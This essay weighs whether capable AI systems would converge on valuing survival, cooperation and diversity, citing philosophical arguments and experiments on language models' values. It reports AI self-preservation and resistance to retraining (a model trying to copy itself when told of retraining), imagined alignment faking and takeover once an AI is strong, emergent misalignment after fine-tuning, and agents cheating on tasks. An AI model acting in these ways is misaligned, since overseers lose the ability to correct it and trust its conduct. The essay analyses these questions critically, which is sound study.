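In 2008 a blogger called Roko proposed basing an objective ethics on instrumental convergence. Humans disagree about what is worth having for its own sake, but almost every kind of agent would pursue some of the same means to its ends. Roko suggested that we adopt these "universal instrumental values" as our final values, and gave creativity as an example.

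One of Roko's readers imagined an agent that wants as much pleasure as possible and another that wants as much suffering as possible. Both want power, but each wants it for agents like itself and would rather see the other weak. Roko replied that he meant only that each agent, *considered in isolation*, would reach the same conclusion about what to do. This is true, but the agents agree only in that both seek power, which puts them in competition with each other.

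Yudkowsky objected that Roko had confused means with ends. Driving helps people buy chocolate and get to dinner parties, and almost any agent would find it useful to be able to travel. By Roko's reasoning, we should therefore drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky also called this double counting. If a concert is worth £50 to you and a ticket is your only way in, the ticket is worth £50 because it gets you into the concert. Adding another £50 for the ticket itself would count the same value twice.

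Yudkowsky also suspected that Roko had noticed only the means that people already like. Many agents would find it useful to get rid of every agent with different goals, if they could do it easily, but hardly anyone would call that a moral value.

These objections seem decisive. People sometimes come to want a means for its own sake, as Mill observed about money, but this psychological fact doesn't show that the means is worth wanting for its own sake. Roko needed another premise, such as "whatever almost every agent needs is good for its own sake", to get from "survival is useful to almost every agent" to "survival is good in itself". That premise is no easier to defend than the premise that whatever all living things pursue is good.

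A weaker argument of Yudkowsky's is that some minds would not adopt a value just because it is universal. A paperclip maximiser could learn that nearly all agents seek power and see no reason to change its goal. Roko objected that this standard would rule out any objective ethics, because someone can always build a machine that disagrees with everything. The objection is fair, since arithmetic stays true even if a machine rejects every theorem. Even so, Roko eventually accepted most of the criticism, including the point that preferring universal values to others is itself a preference an agent can reject.

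### When cooperation pays

Cooperation is also a useful means to many ends, and some writers have concluded from this that intelligent systems will be ethical. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent in their model trades only while it gains more from trade than from force. A much stronger agent could often gain more by force.

Vallstrom (2026) is more optimistic. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, he argues that AI systems subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. He imagines two foragers who find plenty of food on a day when their companions find none. One shares and the other doesn't. When these two later find no food, the one who shared gets help and lives, while the other starves.

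A lucky forager loses little by sharing, because extra food is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Vallstrom thinks the benefit of material resources often grows only with their logarithm. If so, a person with 100 units who gives one to a person with only one loses ln 100 − ln 99, or about 0.01, while the recipient gains ln 2, or about 0.69. Even a selfish giver should expect to benefit if the recipient has more than about a 1 in 69 chance of one day doing the same in return.

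This calculation depends on what the giver wants. Twice as much steel makes twice as many paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser's millionth tonne is worth as much to it as its first. To benefit from sharing, the giver must also have some chance of needing the recipient's help. A forager who can never go hungry, or who can take the recipient's food, gains nothing by sharing.

### A moral sense that its owner can delete

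Sekatskaya compares moral norms to the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately because both animals swim fast. A social species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out, so any intelligent social species is likely to have a rule against killing members of its own group. AI systems that have to cooperate might adopt such norms for the same reason. They could also start with a moral sense absorbed from human writing and their training.

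Even if this happens, the rule protects members of the group, and AI systems might not count humans as members.

Sekatskaya also argues that although people cannot easily rewrite their own brains, an advanced AI might be able to delete its moral sense. It could keep its concern for humans while it depended on them, then remove that concern when it became strong enough to take over.

Her answer uses an imaginary "Psychopathy Pill", which makes people stop caring about babies. Most of us would refuse it, even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment, because we care about babies *now* and don't want to become people who might hurt them. An AI that truly cared about humans would refuse to delete that concern for the same reason.

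The answer is sound, but it applies equally to bad values. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it stop caring about paperclips. So the argument explains how an AI might keep a concern for humans once it had one, but not why it would acquire one. If an AI values cooperation only because cooperation benefits it, it has no reason to refuse a pill that would make it stop valuing cooperation once those benefits end.

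Sekatskaya accepts that the AI must identify with its moral values rather than merely obey them. She thinks this requires letting advanced systems develop their own characters and giving them legal rights, including protection from being changed without their consent. Otherwise, she expects them to fake agreement and wait for a chance to escape. But if developers misjudged a system's values, these rights would stop them from correcting the mistake.

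### Changing goals to win trust

An AI might take on other people's goals deliberately. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are afraid of it and may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It will make fewer paperclips this way, but still more than if it were switched off. Later, for the same reason, it adds the flourishing of humanity to its goal, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful enough to do so.

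In an ordinary repeated game, a player has no reason to keep cooperating once the partner can no longer retaliate. Here the AI's concern for others outlasts the balance of power that produced it. But the AI has to change its goal while it is still weak, and others have to be able to see at least part of that goal. Only pretending to change would serve its old goal even better, and nobody can yet read the goals of large AI systems reliably enough to rule that out.

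Miller and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **The AI is far stronger than everyone else.** It has no need to please anyone, so it keeps its original goal.
- **A few others are strong enough to matter.** It probably changes its goal somewhat to influence how they treat it.
- **Many equally matched AI systems compete to survive.** If they can't agree to limit the competition, each may have to give up nearly all of its original goal to become a better ally or a more dangerous enemy.

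In the third situation, the systems might all end up with nearly the same goal, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The shared goal need not be kind. Omohundro suggested that, to deter attackers, an AI might develop a desire for revenge even when taking it leaves the AI worse off. In a negotiation over $100, an agent that can't bear to receive less than $80 will often get $80, but two such agents negotiating with each other will get nothing. Humans too weak to matter to the competitors would also have no influence on the goal that emerged.

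### When an agent would keep variety

An agent has a reason to keep variety as insurance. Suppose a system needs at least one of its power plants to survive a storm, and each has an even chance of doing so. If *n* plants fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which is 50 per cent for one plant, 75 per cent for two and 87.5 per cent for three. If all the plants have the same design, one flaw may destroy them together, and three are then no safer than one. The system should therefore use several designs. But the tenth plant adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, so insurance is a reason to keep a few kinds of power plant, but not to preserve variety on the scale of a million species.

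Variety is also a source of information. An unfamiliar plant might contain a useful chemical, and an agent that destroyed it could lose the chance to find out. This reason to preserve the plant lasts only until the agent has learned what it wants to know. It might then keep a record of the plant's genes and clear the forest.

Heylighen argues that a variety of values *within* an agent makes it more robust. An animal approaching food may hear a twig crack and run, because its fear overrides its hunger. An agent with many values can adapt like this when its circumstances change, and each value keeps it from taking the others to extremes. This is a reason for an agent to have several values, but it isn't a reason to want other agents with different values around it.

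An agent often has reasons to remove variety as well. Identical machines take fewer resources to repair, and rivals with different goals may get in the way. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the agent turns almost every bit it cares about into a 1 or burns it for energy, which erases any earlier pattern. Competition can also remove variety if agents with one goal win everywhere, but Miller and colleagues note that it can preserve a mixture of aggressive and passive agents, as in the hawk-dove game. In either case, no agent has to value diversity for its own sake.

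### Would competition favour intelligence for its own sake?

Some followers of the philosopher Nick Land expect a different kind of convergence. They think competition will favour systems that want to become more intelligent, and that greater intelligence will eventually be their final goal rather than a means to something else.

In 2026 a defender of this view argued that a system with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, has to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes. A rival that simply values greater ability would avoid this work, so it should win in the long run. The defender added that human goals have changed in a similar way, with our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley leading to telescopes that map the early universe.

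The usual objection is that a paperclip maximiser can also study physics and improve itself, because that leads to more paperclips. It would lose to its rivals only if keeping track of its goal put it at a large enough disadvantage, and nobody has shown that it would. A system could also defeat all its rivals early and then keep its goal without competition. The defender answers that staying in power forever would still require a great deal of intelligence. That may be so, but the system could use its intelligence without valuing it for its own sake.

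The human evidence is also mixed. People have used their intelligence to invent contraception, and many choose to have fewer children than they could, which is a move away from what selection favours.

Even if the prediction is right, it offers humans no protection, as its defender accepts. Systems that cared most about intelligence would preserve themselves, cooperate or keep variety only when doing so made them more intelligent.

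### Do language models want to survive?

Heylighen thinks fears about instrumental convergence are misplaced for today's language models. Living things must constantly maintain and rebuild their bodies, and those that failed to left no descendants, so evolution gave the rest a drive to survive. A language model has no such history. Staff at a data centre keep it running, and if the electricity failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply. People choose models that are useful, and users supply the models' goals. Heylighen concludes that models have no reason to seek power over us.

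But instrumental convergence doesn't require an inborn drive, because a user's goal can give a system a reason to stay on, as with the paperclip system. Heylighen therefore also relies on his argument that an intelligence needs values like ours to tell which possibilities are worth considering. Even a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. No system could check them all, so he thinks none could plan everything around a single goal, and that a language model would never identify turning people into paperclips as a sensible plan.

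Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's argument. The program AlphaZero, which Vallstrom mentions, reached a superhuman level within 24 hours by playing against itself. Its only goal was to win, and it learned which moves were worth considering without any human values. As Heylighen emphasises, the real world is much less orderly than a chessboard, so planning in it is harder. But he doesn't show that human values are the only possible guide. An agent can also benefit from removing a few obvious obstacles, such as a person about to switch it off, without foreseeing every obstacle.

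His picture of a model that does nothing between questions also no longer fits AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sekatskaya points out that chatbots are passive by design, and cites experiments in which models did try to protect themselves. In one setting, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy itself elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of cases after learning that its developer planned to retrain it, compared with 0.5 per cent without that information.

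Sekatskaya takes this as evidence that current models already value self-preservation, but it is better evidence that they sometimes protect their *values*. In its private reasoning, the model described the risk that retraining would change its goals, which included concern for animals. Heylighen can fairly say that the model learned this concern from people, but it still resisted its developers, much as Omohundro predicted when he said that capable systems would try to keep their goals. Human writing is also full of people who want to go on living, so a model that learns human values may learn that one too.

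Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves without human help. If the copies varied, those better at spreading would become more common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They could then evolve their own survival drive and compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

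## What experiments on AI models show about shared values

Researchers can ask dozens of AI models the same question and compare the answers, so the idea that intelligent systems converge on moral truth is partly testable. The best test would use highly capable systems with different training data and different objectives. If they all came to value survival, neither shared training data nor their developers' intentions could explain the agreement.

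Suppose a laboratory trains three systems to the same level of ability. The first learns from human writing with the ethics, religion and politics removed. The second learns from an invented literature whose heroes live alone and admire uniformity, and the third learns from simulated physical worlds, with almost no text. One designs bridges, another trades shares and the last forecasts the weather. The researchers measure each system's values, let all three reason about what is worth doing, and measure again. Both measurements have to cover the systems' choices as well as their answers.

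There would be evidence of convergence if the systems ended up closer together than they began, and if more capable versions moved further. They would also have to sacrifice something for the shared value. All three systems might protect their power supply, but instrumental convergence already predicts that. It would be more surprising if the bridge designer gave up a bridge to save a colony of animals that was no use to it.

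The researchers would also have to decide in advance how much agreement to expect from independent systems. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on this baseline and on the choice of models and questions. For example, students who don't copy from each other will still mostly get the easy exam questions right and the hardest ones wrong.

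### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Today's leading language models fail the first requirement, because they learned from much of the same public internet. Developers then trained most of them to be helpful assistants, often by similar methods.

Models can agree almost completely even when a question has no correct answer and there is nothing to discover. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 one-word tasks, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each task eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers about trees, and "serendipity" made up 46 per cent of the answers when the task was simply to pick a word.

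Parikh also examined open models at successive stages of training. Before any training as assistants, the models chose among about six common answers in each category and ranked the most popular one first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. The largest shift towards common answers after that came when developers trained the models on examples of good replies. Of 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning.

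Models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but overlapping training data is a plausible cause of the rest.

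*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Suppose, as in the calculation about 60 societies, that each independent judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If ten such judges agree, even odds that their answer is right rise to about 58 to 1. If the ten count as only 1.4 judges, the odds rise to less than 2 to 1. Models from different developers are probably more independent than copies of one model, but nobody knows how much more on moral questions.

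### Preferences that grow more alike with scale

The best-known evidence that AI models' values converge is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders, and then calculated the outcome scores that best explained each model's choices.

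Larger models chose more consistently. An inconsistent model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin flips would produce such a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The scores of different models also became more alike as the models did better on a standard test of knowledge, even across developers.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that more capable models have more similar values because their training data overlaps. A larger model usually learns from more text, so it shares more of that text with other models. Believers in moral truth might hope that more capable models are getting closer to it, but ability and shared data tend to increase together, and this experiment cannot separate their effects.

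*AI Values Dashboard* (2026), a follow-up by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, asks newer models to choose between people, companies and countries, for example by saying whose growing influence they would welcome more. Parikh describes the models' rankings as nearly identical. That is a lot of agreement, but a judgment that one company deserves more influence than another is not a universal moral truth.

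Other researchers have found the preferences less stable than they first seemed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the original experiment with 50 outcomes and five models. The models chose between outcomes either without any context or while doing a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order hardly changed, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another depended heavily on the task. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to one human life nearly doubled between tasks.

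Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency in another way. If a model chooses a treatment that eases a disease over a new car, it should also choose a complete cure over the car. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A case passed only if each version did at least as well as the less desirable ones. Across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5 per cent of cases passed. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure, and better versions did generally win more often. However, the results don't support the idea that larger models are more consistent. Without extra reasoning, the full-sized GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54 per cent.

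Models' answers to moral dilemmas can also change for no visible reason. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o answered a trolley problem in two rounds, nine days apart. The share of answers in favour of sacrificing one person to save the others fell from 30 to 14 per cent, although the prompt and model version were the same. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' cultural preferences are also erratic.

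After these criticisms, only a broad ranking remains, in which lives matter more than money and nuclear war is very bad. Most human writing reflects that ranking, so a model could have learned it from its training text.

### A model that argues for moral truth

In 2026 an advocate of moral reasoning by AI asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to work out for itself what matters, answering as a rational and unbiased observer. The model had to make the best case that some things really matter and the best case that value is a human invention, compare them, and write instructions for another model based on its conclusion.

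Claude answered that suffering is bad and flourishing is good for any conscious being, regardless of anyone's preferences. It added that evolution has made moral intuitions unreliable, so any particular moral conclusion could be wrong. Its instructions listed understanding, "genuine connection" and the use of reason as good for beings capable of them. Calling genuine connection good is similar to the narrow claim that affection has value. The list did not include survival for its own sake or diversity.

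The experimenter reports similar conclusions from many other models, including some without the usual safety training, and infers that the models reach them by reasoning about how the world works. The result counts against the rival explanation that models give these answers only because developers trained them to sound nice. But Claude's arguments were all familiar from published philosophy, including the point that pain feels bad in itself, the error theorist's objection that moral facts would be very strange, and the evolutionary debunking argument. A model trained on both sides of the debate, and on what most people concluded, may be reproducing the balance of opinion in its training data.

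The same experimenter suggests a better version, in which developers would train a model on data without moral philosophy or politics, teach it to reason about other subjects, and only then ask it what matters. This would remove only part of the problem, because value judgments are also common in novels, news reports and restaurant reviews.

### How easily training changes values

A little training on an unrelated subject often changes a model's values. One might expect those values to be more stable if the model held them because it had discovered moral truths. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions,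 while the original model never did. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a class on security. Later experiments produced similar changes with bad advice on other subjects, and reversed them with a few hundred good examples.

Training can also improve a model's conduct beyond the task it was trained on. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, describes training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved the models' score on that set, but not their results in separate audits. A moral realist may find this encouraging, because practice in ethical reasoning worked better than training on cases like those in the test. But training on insecure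 code also had effects far beyond coding, so broad effects are no sign that a model has learned something true.

Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences by simulating an assembly of American citizens and training the model to choose as the assembly did. The model's political bias fell, even in situations it wasn't trained on. The same method could presumably give a model the preferences of a much less representative group.

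Models from different developers also have different priorities. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses in more than 70,000 cases. The top priority tended to be ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

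The requests were meant to provoke conflict, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models disagree in ordinary use. The models may agree that all the same values are good to some extent and differ only about how much each one matters. But if moral truth were guiding them, it could not be a truth that settles how much each value matters.

Models can differ even more in how they behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan reported how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so models from the same company can also differ widely.

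### Whose survival models favour

Some models show a preference for their own continued existence, but its strength varies with the model, its training and the situation.

Models generally choose to save human lives over most other things, but they don't treat all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it weighted one life in Japan the same as roughly ten in the United States. The model may deny this preference if asked directly. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' rankings of lives in different regions were among the rankings that changed most when the task changed.

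Ajayi and colleagues found that models chose most consistently in the category "life and species". With reasoning switched on, models kept the right order in 89 per cent of cases in that category, compared with 39 per cent for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that people disagree less in their writing about life and species than about freedom or religion, and that models reproduce both the agreement and the disagreement. If so, models are most consistent about survival because human writers agree more about it, and this consistency gives no reason to think those writers are right.

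### Cooperation between models

The public-goods game is a standard test of cooperation. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. As in a single round of the donation game, each player does better by giving nothing, although everyone gains if all give. Human players usually give a sizable amount at first and less as the game goes on.

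*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that most of the 11 models tested began the game much as people do, but seven ended by giving more than at the start, three gave the same and only one gave less. This looks like a stronger attachment to cooperation than humans have, but it could also result from training the models to be agreeable assistants.

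When the models could pay to punish one another, contributions fell furthest among those that spent the most on punishment. A model's generosity can also change quickly. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), one commercial model's rate of giving to partners it knew nothing about rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days, although the model's name had not changed. However, a report about a model's current partner reduced giving each time, while a report about a third party made no difference.

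Cooperation doesn't guarantee that a group of agents will behave well. In *Aligning AI Teams*, published in November 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues reported that teams could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, with agents in teams checking less and ignoring problems more often. Making one agent responsible for safety helped, but group chats didn't reliably help. In *Worse Together*, published the same month, Paliskara and colleagues studied four simulated settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. These results fit the narrower view that working together is valuable only when it leads to something else worthwhile.

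### How varied models' answers are

A language model will probably say that diversity is good if asked, but its own answers often lack it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. They scored how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82. For "Write a metaphor about time", most replies compared time to a river.

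Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated replies are the wrong comparison, because two metaphors about time share a subject and a form even if their ideas have nothing in common. When the researchers compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. The same objection applies to *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), which reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 when different models interpreted proverbs.

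Some of the effect remains. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors about time compared it to a river.

Parikh avoids the problem by counting single words, and compares the models with American students who had named examples of the same categories. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' replies and 36 per cent of the students'. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the students named the United States and the models almost never did. Asking for something unusual didn't add much variety. When 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers.

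These results show how a system could praise diversity while reducing it. Someone who consults three assistants for three opinions may get nearly the same one each time. The results don't show that models reject diversity, since repeating "oak" isn't a judgment about whether variety is good.

### From stated values to conduct

Most of these experiments record models' stated preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often differ from behaviour, in models as in people. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the option they had scored highest just over 60 per cent of the time.

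Models' choices in realistic situations may be a better guide than the values they state. In *LitmusValues*, Chiu (2026) inferred models' priorities from their choices in dilemmas about risks such as power seeking. Those priorities helped to predict risky behaviour, including on a separate test. But *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, which used data from Zhang and colleagues, found that a model's ranking of values only sometimes predicts its behaviour. So even if every model stated the same values, developers would still need to check how each one behaves.

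We can reasonably expect current models to agree on broad questions that human writing has largely settled, and to agree much less when values conflict. Even that agreement may not last, because a developer can train a model to have different values.

More capable models may well agree with each other more. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made every size of GPT-5.4 more consistent, and future models will learn partly from text that earlier ones wrote. But models can each be consistent and still have different values, and learning from each other's text would make their agreement even weaker evidence of truth. Agreement could also decline if developers train models less on human writing and more through practice at particular tasks, since those tasks can have different goals.

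Researchers could try a limited version of the decisive test now by training small models on carefully filtered text. If those models failed to converge, believers in moral convergence could reasonably reply that only much more intelligent systems would discover the truth. A result that both sides accepted would therefore require very capable systems, and their developers would have to choose how to train them before knowing whether they would converge.
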